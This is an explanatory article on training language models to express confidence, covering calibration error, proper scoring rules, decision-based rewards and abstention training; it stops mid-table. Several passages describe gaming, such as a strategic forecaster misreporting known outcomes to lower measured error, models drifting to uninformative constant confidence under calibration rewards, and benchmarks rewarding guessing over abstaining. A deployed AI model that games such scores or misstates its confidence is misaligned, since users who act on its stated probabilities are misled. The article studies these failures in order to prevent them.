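# Training language models to express uncertainty through the decisions it supports

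## What does it mean to train a model's expressed uncertainty against decisions?

A language model's answers convey more or less confidence, sometimes through a percentage, sometimes through a hedge like "probably", and often only through an assured tone. Developers can train that confidence just as they train the answers. The established method is to have the model report a probability and score it against whether the answer was right. Decision-based training instead rewards the model for how its text affects someone who has to make a decision. The reward can depend on the forecast that person forms, whether they act on the answer, or how the action turns out.

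A technician asks a model which spare part fits a machine. If she orders the part it names, she saves a day if the model is right and loses four if it is wrong. She can also ignore the answer and use the manual, which neither saves nor loses time. When the answer has probability p of being right, ordering saves an expected p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4 days, which is positive only when p is above 0.8, her decision threshold. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) write the same trade-off for any threshold t: a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −t/(1 − t), and abstaining scores 0. Setting t to 0.8 gives the technician's penalty of 4.

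Suppose the model states 95% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time. The technician expects to gain three quarters of a day per order but loses a day on average. She also loses time, though less visibly, when the model understates its confidence. If it states 70% for answers that are right 90% of the time, she consults the manual and forgoes an average of half a day per order.

Gaps of this kind are common. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and found that they stated 88% confidence on average but were correct 79% of the time. The technician's threshold lies between those two figures. Overconfidence was worst on hard material, while most models were underconfident on easy question sets. On logic problems from the American law school admission test, the models were right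 58.6% of the time, so if the technician acted on every answer, she would lose more than a day per answer on average.

Newer models vary in how well calibrated they are. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six of them 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. When given only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 98.5% and was right 82.9% of the time. The technician would still come out slightly ahead on those figures, but someone who loses nine days to a wrong answer would come out far behind. Anthropic's Fable 5 was almost exactly calibrated when it stated 90% or more, but only 65% of its 20 answers with stated confidence in the 80s were right. The sample is small, and Sánchez's audit found that the grader had rejected some correct answers for their wording, so the true gaps are probably narrower.

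### Calibration, and why it is not enough

The percentage in the text, along with whatever the hedges, tone and detail imply, is the model's expressed confidence. It need not match anything inside the model. Researchers estimate internal confidence, the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, from the agreement among repeated answers to one question, or from probes, which are small classifiers that take the model's internal activity as input. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) lists these methods.

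Expressed confidence is calibrated when it agrees with frequency: of the answers given 70%, 70% are right. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

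A perfect ECE of zero is surprisingly easy to reach, even for a model that doesn't help the technician. Suppose she asks 100 questions, 50 about common parts, where the model is right 90% of the time, and 50 about rare parts, where it is right 50% of the time. Overall it is right on 70. Model A states "70%" every time, so all its answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 70%, and its ECE is zero. But 70% is below her threshold, so she never orders anything and the model is useless to her. (Had the average been 85%, she would have ordered everything, including the rare parts.) Model B gives the same answers but states 90% for the common parts and 50% for the rare ones. Its ECE is also zero, but she orders the common parts, gains half a day on each and finishes 25 days ahead.

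Unlike A, B can separate right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure of this ability is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A scores 0.5, the same as chance, and B scores 0.74. AUROC has the opposite weakness because it depends only on how the answers are ranked by confidence. If B stated 99% and 95% for the two groups, it would still score 0.74, but the technician would order everything and lose 50 days.

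Xia and colleagues simulated the constant-confidence case with 100,000 questions of varying difficulty. Always stating the overall average gave an ECE of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50. *CALIBER* (2026) warns of the same problem, so it reports AUROC beside ECE. Measurements of real models show something similar. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence and a signal based on behavioural consensus had statistically indistinguishable ECEs, 0.036 and 0.043. But the consensus signal had more than double the resolution, meaning the spread in accuracy between its high-confidence and low-confidence answers. The two figures come from different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough.

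Model A also shows that a model can be calibrated without being honest. If its internal confidence was 90% on the common parts and 50% on the rare ones, then "70%" misreports its confidence in every answer, even though 70% of the answers are right. Honest calibration requires expressed confidence to match both the model's internal confidence and how often it is right.

### Scores that make honesty pay

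ECE is measured over a batch of answers, but training needs a reward for each one. A model can also bring ECE to zero with uninformative probabilities. If c is the stated probability and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the Brier score gives a reward of −(c − z)². The log score gives ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Both are proper scoring rules, which *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines as rules whose expected reward is highest when the forecast equals the true probability. They are also strictly proper, because no other forecast has as high an expected reward.

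Under the Brier score, if an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports confidence c, the expected reward is −(c − p)² − p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on c, and the first is zero only at c = p, so the expected reward is highest when the model reports the true probability. The table shows this for both scores, using an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Expected Brier reward | Expected log reward | Expected linear reward |
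|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.250 | −0.693 | 0.500 |
| 70% | −0.210 | −0.611 | 0.580 |
| 90% | −0.250 | −0.765 | 0.660 |
| 99% | −0.294 | −1.389 | 0.696 |

The last column shows a plausible rule that gives a score of c for a right answer and 1 − c for a wrong one. Its expected score keeps rising until c reaches 100%, so training on it would push every belief above 50% up to 100%. The expected values of the two proper scores peak at 70%, the model's actual belief. The log score penalizes confident errors more heavily, because its penalty grows without limit as c approaches 100%, while the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

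Unlike ECE, the Brier score distinguishes A from B. Expressed as an error, where lower is better, it averages 0.21 for A and 0.17 for B, and the difference of 0.04 is B's resolution. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to compare 15 models on 200 unpublished four-option questions. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence gives an error of 0.1875. The two best models reached 0.103, and five models did worse than 0.1875. Brier error also falls when a model gets more answers right, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

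### Training the reported number

According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and no special training state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when a user simply asks for a percentage. Developers have two main ways to change this. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model example texts and adjust it to make such texts more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a rule scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

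Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024) use the supervised approach in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*. They had Google's Gemini 1.0 models answer trivia questions and then judge each answer true or false, and they took the probability of "true" as internal confidence. They corrected this probability using a small set of questions with known answers, then converted it into a phrase expressing uncertainty, based on a survey of what people take such phrases to mean. They attached the phrase to the answer and fine-tuned the model on the result. The fine-tuned models' hedges were well calibrated on new questions, especially when the hedge came after the answer, where it could not influence which answer the model gave. The method depends on a usable internal measure of confidence. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, the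 self-judgements were too poor even after correction, so the team left that dataset out of the fine-tuning.

*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) instead derives the target from how often a model's repeated answers to the same question agree. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76, while accuracy across the test sets barely changed. But a model trained to state confidence in single answers did not reliably get better at choosing which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, so the skill it learned may be narrow. *ConfTuner* (2025) needs no such targets and fine-tunes the model to state its confidence, using a version of the Brier score directly as the loss.

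The reinforcement learning counterpart is RLCR, which gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty. The reward is z − (c − z)², where c is the model's stated confidence and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training of this general kind can work well. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049 while accuracy stayed almost unchanged at about 36%. The Brier error fell to 0.166. A model that always stated 36% would get about 0.23, so the trained model must have learned to state higher confidence for answers that were more likely to be right.

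That does not always happen. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model with RLCR and found that ECE fell but AUROC did not improve, a drift towards model A. They argue that reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model already tries. Before training, fewer than 5% of the model's answers carried a confidence below 50%, so low values rarely earned any reward. Supervised fine-tuning on the full range of confidence values before reinforcement learning largely fixed this. A proper score therefore determines which report is best but does not guarantee that training will find it.

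### From the number to the decision

Even when a model is perfectly trained to state its confidence as a number, users also read the rest of its response. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a model's explanations without its internal probabilities and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Participants overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve the answers. A reward computed from the number alone does not address either effect.

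Hedging in words adds a further difficulty, because each word covers a range of probabilities. In the phrase table that Chaudhry and colleagues used, "likely" covers 75% to 86%. The technician's threshold lies in the middle of that range, so the word doesn't tell her whether the probability is above or below it, though it would be enough for a colleague with a threshold of 60%. Long answers are harder still, because one paragraph may contain a dozen claims and no single number covers them all.

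Training can apply a reward at four points between the model's text and its consequences. Suppose the model writes that it is "95% sure" of a part, adds a sentence of expert-sounding detail, and is wrong.

| The reward depends on | What the trainer must observe | Reward in this case |
|---|---|---|
| the reported number | the number and the right answer | −0.90 (Brier) |
| the reader's forecast | the probability a reader forms from the whole text | −3.91 (log score, if the detail lifts the reader to 98%) |
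| the accept-or-decline choice | whether the listener acts, and the right answer | −4 |
| the outcome of the choice | what actually happened afterwards | perhaps −4, perhaps −1 if the supplier swaps the part quickly |

The values can't be compared across rows because the scales differ, but the rows respond to different things. The expert-sounding detail doesn't change the first row and makes the second worse. The third depends on the technician's payoffs. The last comes closest to what she cares about, but it is affected by luck, since a wrong part sometimes fits. It is also the hardest to collect. Band and colleagues considered training on users' real losses but chose the reader's forecast instead, because a trainer would have to trace what people learned from a text to their later decisions, and then trace those decisions back to the text.

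Moving the reward down this table raises the separate questions of whether users decide better and whether the model is honest. Suppose a model C states 99% for the common parts and 10% for the rare ones. The technician orders the same parts as with B and gains the same 25 days, so a reward based only on the technician's payoffs would score B and C equally. But C's ECE is about 0.25, and neither of its numbers is accurate. A user with a threshold of 95% would trust the 99%, order the common parts and lose a day on each.

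## When does rewarding good decisions reward honest probabilities?

A reward based only on the technician's payoffs can't distinguish the accurate model B from the distorted model C, but one that also included the payoffs of the user with a 95% threshold would favour B. Whether rewarding good decisions rewards honest probabilities therefore depends on which users' payoffs the reward includes.

Take a single user with threshold t and the payoffs given earlier: 1 for a right answer, −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one and 0 for declining. If the answer has probability p of being right, accepting it is worth on average

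p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The denominator is positive, so accepting pays exactly when p is greater than t.

Now suppose the model states confidence c and the user accepts the answer when c is at least t. The expected reward is (p − t)/(1 − t) for any c at or above t, and zero for any c below it. With t at 0.8, an answer that has a 90% chance of being right earns an expected 0.5 whether the model states 81% or 99%. An answer with a 60% chance earns nothing whether the model states 5% or 79%. Stating the honest probability always maximizes expected reward, but so does stating any other number on the same side of 0.8, so an observer learns only which side the model's belief lies on. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, call such a rule "merely proper", as opposed to strictly proper.

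### Averaging over many users

A second user with a threshold of 0.5 would help, because the reward would then separate beliefs below 0.5, between 0.5 and 0.8, and above 0.8. Each further threshold narrows the room for misreporting. In the limit, the thresholds cover the whole range from 0 to 1, and a weight w(t) gives the relative importance of users at each threshold t. Everyone whose threshold is below c accepts the answer, and everyone else declines and contributes nothing. The average reward is

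- for a right answer: ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt
- for a wrong answer: −∫₀ᶜ w(t) · t/(1 − t) dt

The model now maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true belief, p. As the reported confidence c rises from zero, it reaches the thresholds of more users, and each user with threshold t gains an expected (p − t)/(1 − t). This gain is positive when t is below p and negative when t is above it, so the expected reward rises until c equals p and then falls. Wu and colleagues prove that p is the unique best report for any weight on the thresholds that is positive almost everywhere. If the weight were zero between 0.6 and 0.7, a model with a belief of 65% could report any value in that range without lowering its expected reward.

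With a uniform weight, the integrals give c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. This is the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) that Wu and colleagues propose. The logarithm appears because the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as a user's threshold approaches 1.

With the weight 2(1 − t), a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c², which is the RLCR reward from the previous section. That reward therefore equals the average payoff of a population of users, three quarters of whom have thresholds below 0.5, even though it looks like a calibration score plus a bonus for correctness.

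The table shows the expected rewards for an answer with a 70% chance of being right. The BAS column is c + 0.3 · ln(1 − c).

| Stated confidence | One user, threshold 0.8 | Brier plus correctness | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.490 | 0.339 |
| 95% | −0.5 | 0.428 | 0.051 |
| 99% | −0.5 | 0.406 | −0.392 |

Both averaged rewards peak at 70%. Overstating by 25 points lowers the Brier reward as much as understating by 25 points, but under BAS, overstating lowers the reward about four times as much as understating. Training seldom reaches the optimum, so the shape of the reward around the peak influences the probabilities a model ends up stating. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) orders a series of such rewards by how heavily they penalize overconfidence, with BAS at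 the heavy end. In its experiments on text and mathematics questions, models tended to be relatively overconfident under lighter penalties and relatively underconfident under heavier ones, as the ordering predicted.

The weights depend on how one measures payoffs. A user with a threshold of 0.99 gains 1 from a right answer and loses 99 from a wrong one, so a "uniform" average gives this user far larger stakes than a user at 0.5, who gains 1 or loses 1. If every user's gain and loss are rescaled to add up to the same total, the Brier reward becomes the uniform average and BAS gives much more weight to cautious users. Neither scaling is the correct one, so someone has to decide how much a cautious user's losses count.

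### Proper scores as populations of users

BAS and RLCR are two cases of a general result. *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) gives a way to compare forecasters that includes all proper scoring rules and all simple two-decision problems as special cases. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) illustrates the connection with a person who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain but doesn't yet know what she will have to decide. She might have to choose whether to take an umbrella, drive instead of walking, or accept a bet. Averaging her expected losses over those decisions gives a proper scoring rule, and the mix of decisions she expects to face determines which one.

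*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows that if a user always picks the action that is best for the stated probability, her loss is a proper score of that probability. This is because, when p is the true chance, the action that is best for p does at least as well as any action she would choose after a different report. The paper also shows the converse, that one can build any bounded proper score from yes-or-no decisions, each with its own threshold, plus a term that depends only on the outcome.

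A reward based on users' decisions is therefore often a proper score already, and its weights set how much each user counts. Choosing between "scoring the probability" and "rewarding good decisions" then amounts to choosing weights. The log score also fits this pattern, with a weight of 1/t in the units used here. This weight counts users with low thresholds most heavily, so the log score severely penalizes a model for stating 1% on a right answer, while BAS gives that answer 0.01. Wu and colleagues compare two models on one right answer and one wrong answer. A model that states 99.9% on both has the same average log loss, 3.45, as a model that states 0.1% on both. The first model's BAS is −2.45, but the second's is 0.0005 because it leads almost all users to decline the answers and so does little harm.

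The equivalence holds only if users act on the stated probability without adjusting it. Suppose the technician has learned that the model exaggerates, and subtracts ten points from whatever it states. She now orders only when it states 90% or more. If the model believes the probability is 85%, ordering is worthwhile, but the model earns her payoff by stating 95% and nothing by stating 85%. The reward therefore favours stating a probability that is accurate after she subtracts ten points.

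The result also takes the answer as given and applies only to the confidence the model should attach to it. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane note that adding a constant reward for correctness doesn't change the best confidence to report. Such constants do affect whether a model could get more reward by answering wrongly on purpose, a separate problem discussed in its own section below.

### Twelve models scored by their users' payoffs

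Wu and colleagues used BAS to test twelve models on three datasets: SimpleQA (short factual questions), MedQA (multiple-choice medical exam questions), and the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each model gave an answer and a confidence together. A model that always stated 0% would lead every user to decline and would score zero, so zero is a useful reference point.

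All twelve models scored above zero on MedQA, between 0.39 and 0.76, and below zero on SimpleQA, from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o-mini. Averaged over thresholds, people who trusted the stated confidence on SimpleQA would have done better to ignore the models. A more accurate model did not always score higher. On AIME, GPT-4o solved 11.7% of the problems and scored −5.06, while the smallest Mistral model solved 5.0% and scored −1.68. AIME has only 60 problems, so small differences there mean little.

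Similar calibration errors sometimes concealed large differences in decision value. The clearest case is a pair of models, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | ECE | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Llama 3.3 | 19.4% | 0.681 | −2.97 |
| SimpleQA | Mistral Medium | 20.2% | 0.688 | −1.26 |
| AIME | Llama 3.3 | 8.3% | 0.528 | −3.81 |
| AIME | Mistral Medium | 30.0% | 0.548 | −1.42 |

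Part of the AIME gap comes from Mistral's higher accuracy. On SimpleQA, where the two models were about equally accurate and ranked right answers above wrong ones about equally well, Wu and colleagues trace the difference to wrong answers that Llama gave with confidence close to 100%. Raising the confidence of a wrong answer from 90% to 99% adds only 0.09 to the gap between confidence and accuracy that ECE measures, but it lowers that answer's BAS from −1.40 to −3.62.

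How serious this is depends on how the score weights users' thresholds. Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 99.99%, where a wrong answer scores about −8.2. Users with thresholds above 0.9 account for more than 80% of that penalty, although they make up a tenth of the assumed population. If few real users have thresholds that high, Llama and Mistral are closer than the table suggests. Wu and colleagues also rescored DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Grok-3 with weights that favour high thresholds even more. GPT-4o's score on AIME fell from −5.06 to −13.61, but the three models ranked in the same order as before on every dataset.

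Correcting the stated confidences afterwards removed most of the harm. Wu and colleagues used questions with known answers to learn a mapping from stated confidence to observed accuracy, then applied it to new questions. On SimpleQA, Llama's ECE fell from 0.681 to 0.015 and its BAS rose from −2.97 to 0.02. A model that stated Llama's overall accuracy, 19.4%, on every question would also have a BAS of about 0.02. The corrected numbers no longer mislead users, but they hardly help them pick out the right answers, much like model A's constant 70%. Changing the prompt to ask for three candidate answers with a probability for each, and keeping the most likely one, also helped, raising Llama's BAS to −0.25.

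Newer models from the same developers have superseded GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Grok-3, Grok-3 Mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.3, so the scores describe an earlier generation. Overconfidence may persist in the newer models. In Sánchez's small test, GPT-5.6 Sol stated 98.5% confidence on average but got 82.9% of answers right. A model with that accuracy would have a BAS of about 0.27 if it stated 98.5% on every question, and about 0.53 if it stated 82.9%.

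### Guarantees for unknown users

A developer rarely knows the probability thresholds at which a model's users will act. Under a strictly proper score, a model gets its best expected score by reporting honest probabilities, whatever those thresholds are. But real models don't reach the best possible score, and a model with a better average score than another can still be worse for a particular user.

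In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, an event happens half the time, and a forecaster always states either 0% or 100% and is right in 80% of cases. The forecaster's average Brier error is 0.20, better than the 0.25 from always stating 50%. A gambler must bet on every event. Betting that it happens wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and betting against it wins 0.1 or loses 0.9. If he acts on the constant 50%, he always bets that the event happens and earns 0.4 per round on average, compared with 0.3 if he trusts the forecaster. The forecaster's overconfident 0% forecasts lead him into bad bets, and the Brier score gives decisions like his too little weight to reflect this. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that such examples exist for every bounded proper score.

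Researchers have responded with criteria that cover whole classes of users at once. These criteria differ in which users they protect and in what they compare those users' results with.

**Decision calibration** concerns forecasts over many possible outcomes, such as which of 50 parts fits a machine. Full calibration would mean that, among all the cases with the same list of 50 probabilities, each part turns out to be the right one as often as stated. The same list hardly ever recurs, and the number of examples needed to achieve full calibration grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) instead requires that a chosen set of decision-makers be unable to distinguish the forecasts from the truth, so that the losses they predict from the forecasts match their actual losses on average. If the set includes all possible decision-makers, this is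 equivalent to full calibration. If it includes only people who choose among a limited number of actions, the number of examples needed grows far more slowly, but the guarantee doesn't cover anyone with more actions than the limit. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) finds that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two actions.

**U-calibration**, from Kleinberg and colleagues, covers every user with bounded payoffs. It measures how much the worst-affected user loses by trusting the forecasts instead of always acting on the overall frequency. If the error stays small relative to the number of forecasts, no user does noticeably worse than that baseline. This is a modest standard, and forecasts can meet it while being plainly miscalibrated. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who states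 25% for events that never happen and 75% for events that always do. If these were forecasts about spare parts, the technician would never order, since 75% is below her threshold, and she would forgo a full day on every part that fits. The U-calibration error would still be zero, because she would not have ordered at the overall frequency of 50% either.

Hu and Wu's **calibration decision loss** closes that gap. It is the most that any user whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 could gain, per decision, by replacing each stated probability with the frequency actually observed for it. The loss is zero only when the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

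Hu and Wu show that this loss is at least the square of the ECE and at most twice the ECE. ECE can therefore overstate the harm. Suppose a forecaster states 40% on days when it rains 20% of the time and 60% on days when it rains 80% of the time. The ECE is 0.2, yet someone who takes an umbrella at 50% or above loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts would not change any of their choices. Someone with a threshold of 70% would lose, because they would leave the umbrella at home on the days with a 60% forecast, when the true chance of rain is 80%.

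The upper bound scales with the span of the payoffs. If they span one unit, an ECE of 0.05 means that no user can lose more than 0.1 per decision through miscalibration. If a user gains 1 from a right answer and loses 99 from a wrong one, the payoffs span 100 units and the bound rises to 10 units per decision. A model can therefore have a modest ECE and a terrible BAS. Calibration decision loss also doesn't measure how informative the probabilities are, so Model A, with its constant 70%, has a loss of zero even though it is useless to the technician.

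Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* that nobody can estimate calibration decision loss reliably from a finite sample. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a slightly different probability each time, each forecast has only one outcome, and in hindsight one could "correct" it to exactly 0 or 1. In their example, the measured loss stays above 1/9 however large the sample. They propose that users round forecasts before acting on them, so that each rounded value has many outcomes, and they introduce a new measure with a guarantee for users who act in roughly this way. The problem is milder for a language model that states whole percentages, because it can give only 101 different forecasts.

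### Why calibration error makes a poor reward

Even if low calibration error protects users, training on it directly may not reward honest probabilities, because an honest forecaster does not always have the lowest measured error.

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with events that come in blocks of three: a fair coin flip, an event that certainly won't happen, and an event that certainly will. An honest forecaster states 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 blocks, the coin will typically land heads a few more or fewer than 50 times, so the 50% forecasts will look slightly miscalibrated. A strategic forecaster also states 50% for the coin, but then states 50% for one of the other events too: the impossible one if the coin landed heads, or the certain one if it landed tails. Each block then contains two forecasts of 50%, exactly one of which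 comes true, so his measured calibration error is zero even though he misreported something he knew for certain in every block. The Brier score penalizes this misreporting, since his total error per block is 0.5 and the honest forecaster's is 0.25.

Haghtalab and colleagues prove that a widely used smoothed version of calibration error also has the defect in this example whenever events are independent and none is nearly certain. Decision-based measures can have this defect too, including U-calibration error and maximum swap regret, which is closely related to calibration decision loss.

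A language model in training usually can't copy the strategic forecaster, because it answers a batch of questions without seeing the outcomes as it goes. But scoring by batch creates a similar problem. Suppose a trainer rewards low ECE on batches of 100 questions, half about common parts and half about rare ones. Model B honestly states 90% for common parts and 50% for rare ones, but chance moves the observed frequencies in both groups, and its ECE averages about 0.045. Model A states 70% for every question, so its chance deviations fall into one bin and partly cancel, and its ECE averages about 0.033. The trainer would therefore reward the model for no longer distinguishing common parts from rare ones, although that distinction is what makes it useful.

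*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) describes the same incentive for a doctor who estimates the risk that a tumour is present. If a hospital judged her by a flawed measure, she could look better calibrated by reporting a risk different from her real estimate.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a better measure, which computes the smoothed error on a random subset of the forecasts so that a strategic forecaster can't know which past deviations need balancing. Under this measure, the error from honest forecasting is within a constant factor of the lowest achievable. For batches of forecasts, *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* goes further and constructs measures whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports its true beliefs.

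These new calibration measures are useful for evaluation because a good one gives an honest forecaster an average error close to zero. A proper score may not. An honest forecaster of coin flips always has a Brier error of 0.25, and that number alone doesn't show whether the forecaster is calibrated. For training, the users' payoffs are a simpler reward. According to *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025), maximizing the payoffs of people who act on a forecast always gives an aligned forecaster a reason to report its beliefs, whereas minimizing a measure of their regret may not.

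## Can a model learn to answer or abstain at an error cost the user states?

Even when the model gives honest probabilities, the technician has to compare each one with her threshold. She could instead tell the model that a wrong part costs her four times what a right one saves, and ask it to name a part only when its chance of being right is above 0.8. Most models have had little training in this because the tests developers use to compare them usually give no credit for declining to answer.

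### Why models guess

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 1% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.01, while abstaining scores 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, whatever the model believes. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but a grader following its instructions may still rank a fair answer containing factual errors above an admission of ignorance. Developers pick models and training methods by these scores, so they end up favouring models that guess.

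The *Nature* version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), illustrates this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini is more accurate, but if a point were deducted for each wrong answer, it would score about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

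As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose writing the scoring rule into the question. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and it states the payoffs that the earlier sections used for a user with threshold t. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give penalties of 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. (The preprint misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.) The stated threshold is an explicit confidence target. Kalai and colleagues call it "behavioral calibration" when a model answers if its chance of being right is above the target and abstains otherwise. An evaluator can test for this by comparing accuracy and error rates across targets, without asking the model for a probability.

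Stating the penalty for errors also makes it possible for one model to be the best for every user. If the penalty is hidden, the best model depends on its size, with higher penalties favoring models that abstain more often. A model that is given the penalty can adjust how often it abstains to match.

Some models already respond to instructions about when to abstain. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, stating a confidence threshold for answering that was equivalent to each error penalty. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose. At a penalty of 1, stating the threshold raised every model's average score, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

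The same experiment shows how grading affects which safeguards developers adopt. As a safeguard, each model answered twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors, but under ordinary grading it lowered the accuracy of all four models; Grok 4's fell from 49% to 36%. When the prompt stated the grading rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, where abstaining makes no sense, the model used the second answer to choose the better of the two.

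### One penalty for everyone

Training can change a model's behavior more than instructions can. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5 for answering. It trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on CRAG, a set of factual questions. Before training, the larger model, Llama 3.1, was wrong on 43.5% of the test questions and right on 48.8% when given retrieved documents. After training, it was wrong on 19.4% and right on 56.6%. A version trained with abstentions scored as errors was right on 60.3%, but it almost never abstained and was wrong on 39.5%.

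However, the penalty is fixed during training, so the risk of error at which the model should abstain is fixed too. Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of +0.5 and −0.5 for abstaining. The table adds the threshold each reward implies and what the technician would gain or lose if she ordered every part the model named.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Technician's result per 100 questions |
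|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | −50 days |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | −21 days |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | −13 days |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the neutral reward gives the best balance, but they measure balance as the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the neutral reward itself. Under the technician's payoffs, the third model is the best of the three, but she would still do better using the manual every time.

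In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) vary the credit for abstaining during training, using the model's several attempts at each question to gauge its confidence. Their method beat the fixed three-way reward on 17 of 31 datasets. It adapts to what the model knows, but the user still cannot set the cost of an error.

A method called Reinforced Hesitation gives users a choice of penalty by training a separate model for each one, according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026). Its developers argued that a single model lacks the capacity to serve every attitude to risk. Jiayun Wu, Jiashuo Liu and colleagues nevertheless tried to train a single model, with a method called Explicit Risk Thresholding. They drew a target at random for each training question, wrote it into the prompt and set the penalty to match. The model's rate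 of wrong answers stayed much the same whatever target the prompt gave. Wu, Liu and colleagues attributed this to noise from training on many targets at once. He, He and colleagues reproduced the failure and traced it to a specific step in the training algorithm.

### How training erased the target

The algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which TruthRL also uses. It has four steps:

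1. The model writes a group of responses to the same question, eight in the experiments by He and colleagues.
2. A checker gives each response its reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model to make responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. A larger advantage has a stronger effect, up to a cap.

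Suppose six of the eight responses are right and two are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 1 and −1, and their average is 0.5. The right answers are 0.5 above the average and the wrong ones 1.5 below. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, 0.87, gives advantages of 0.58 and −1.73. With a penalty of 9, the average drops to −1.5. The right answers are 2.5 above it and the wrong ones 7.5 below, but the standard deviation rises to 4.33, so the advantages are still 0.58 and −1.73.

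| Group of eight | Penalty | Reward minus average | Advantage after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| six right, two wrong | 1 | 0.50 and −1.50 | 0.58 and −1.73 |
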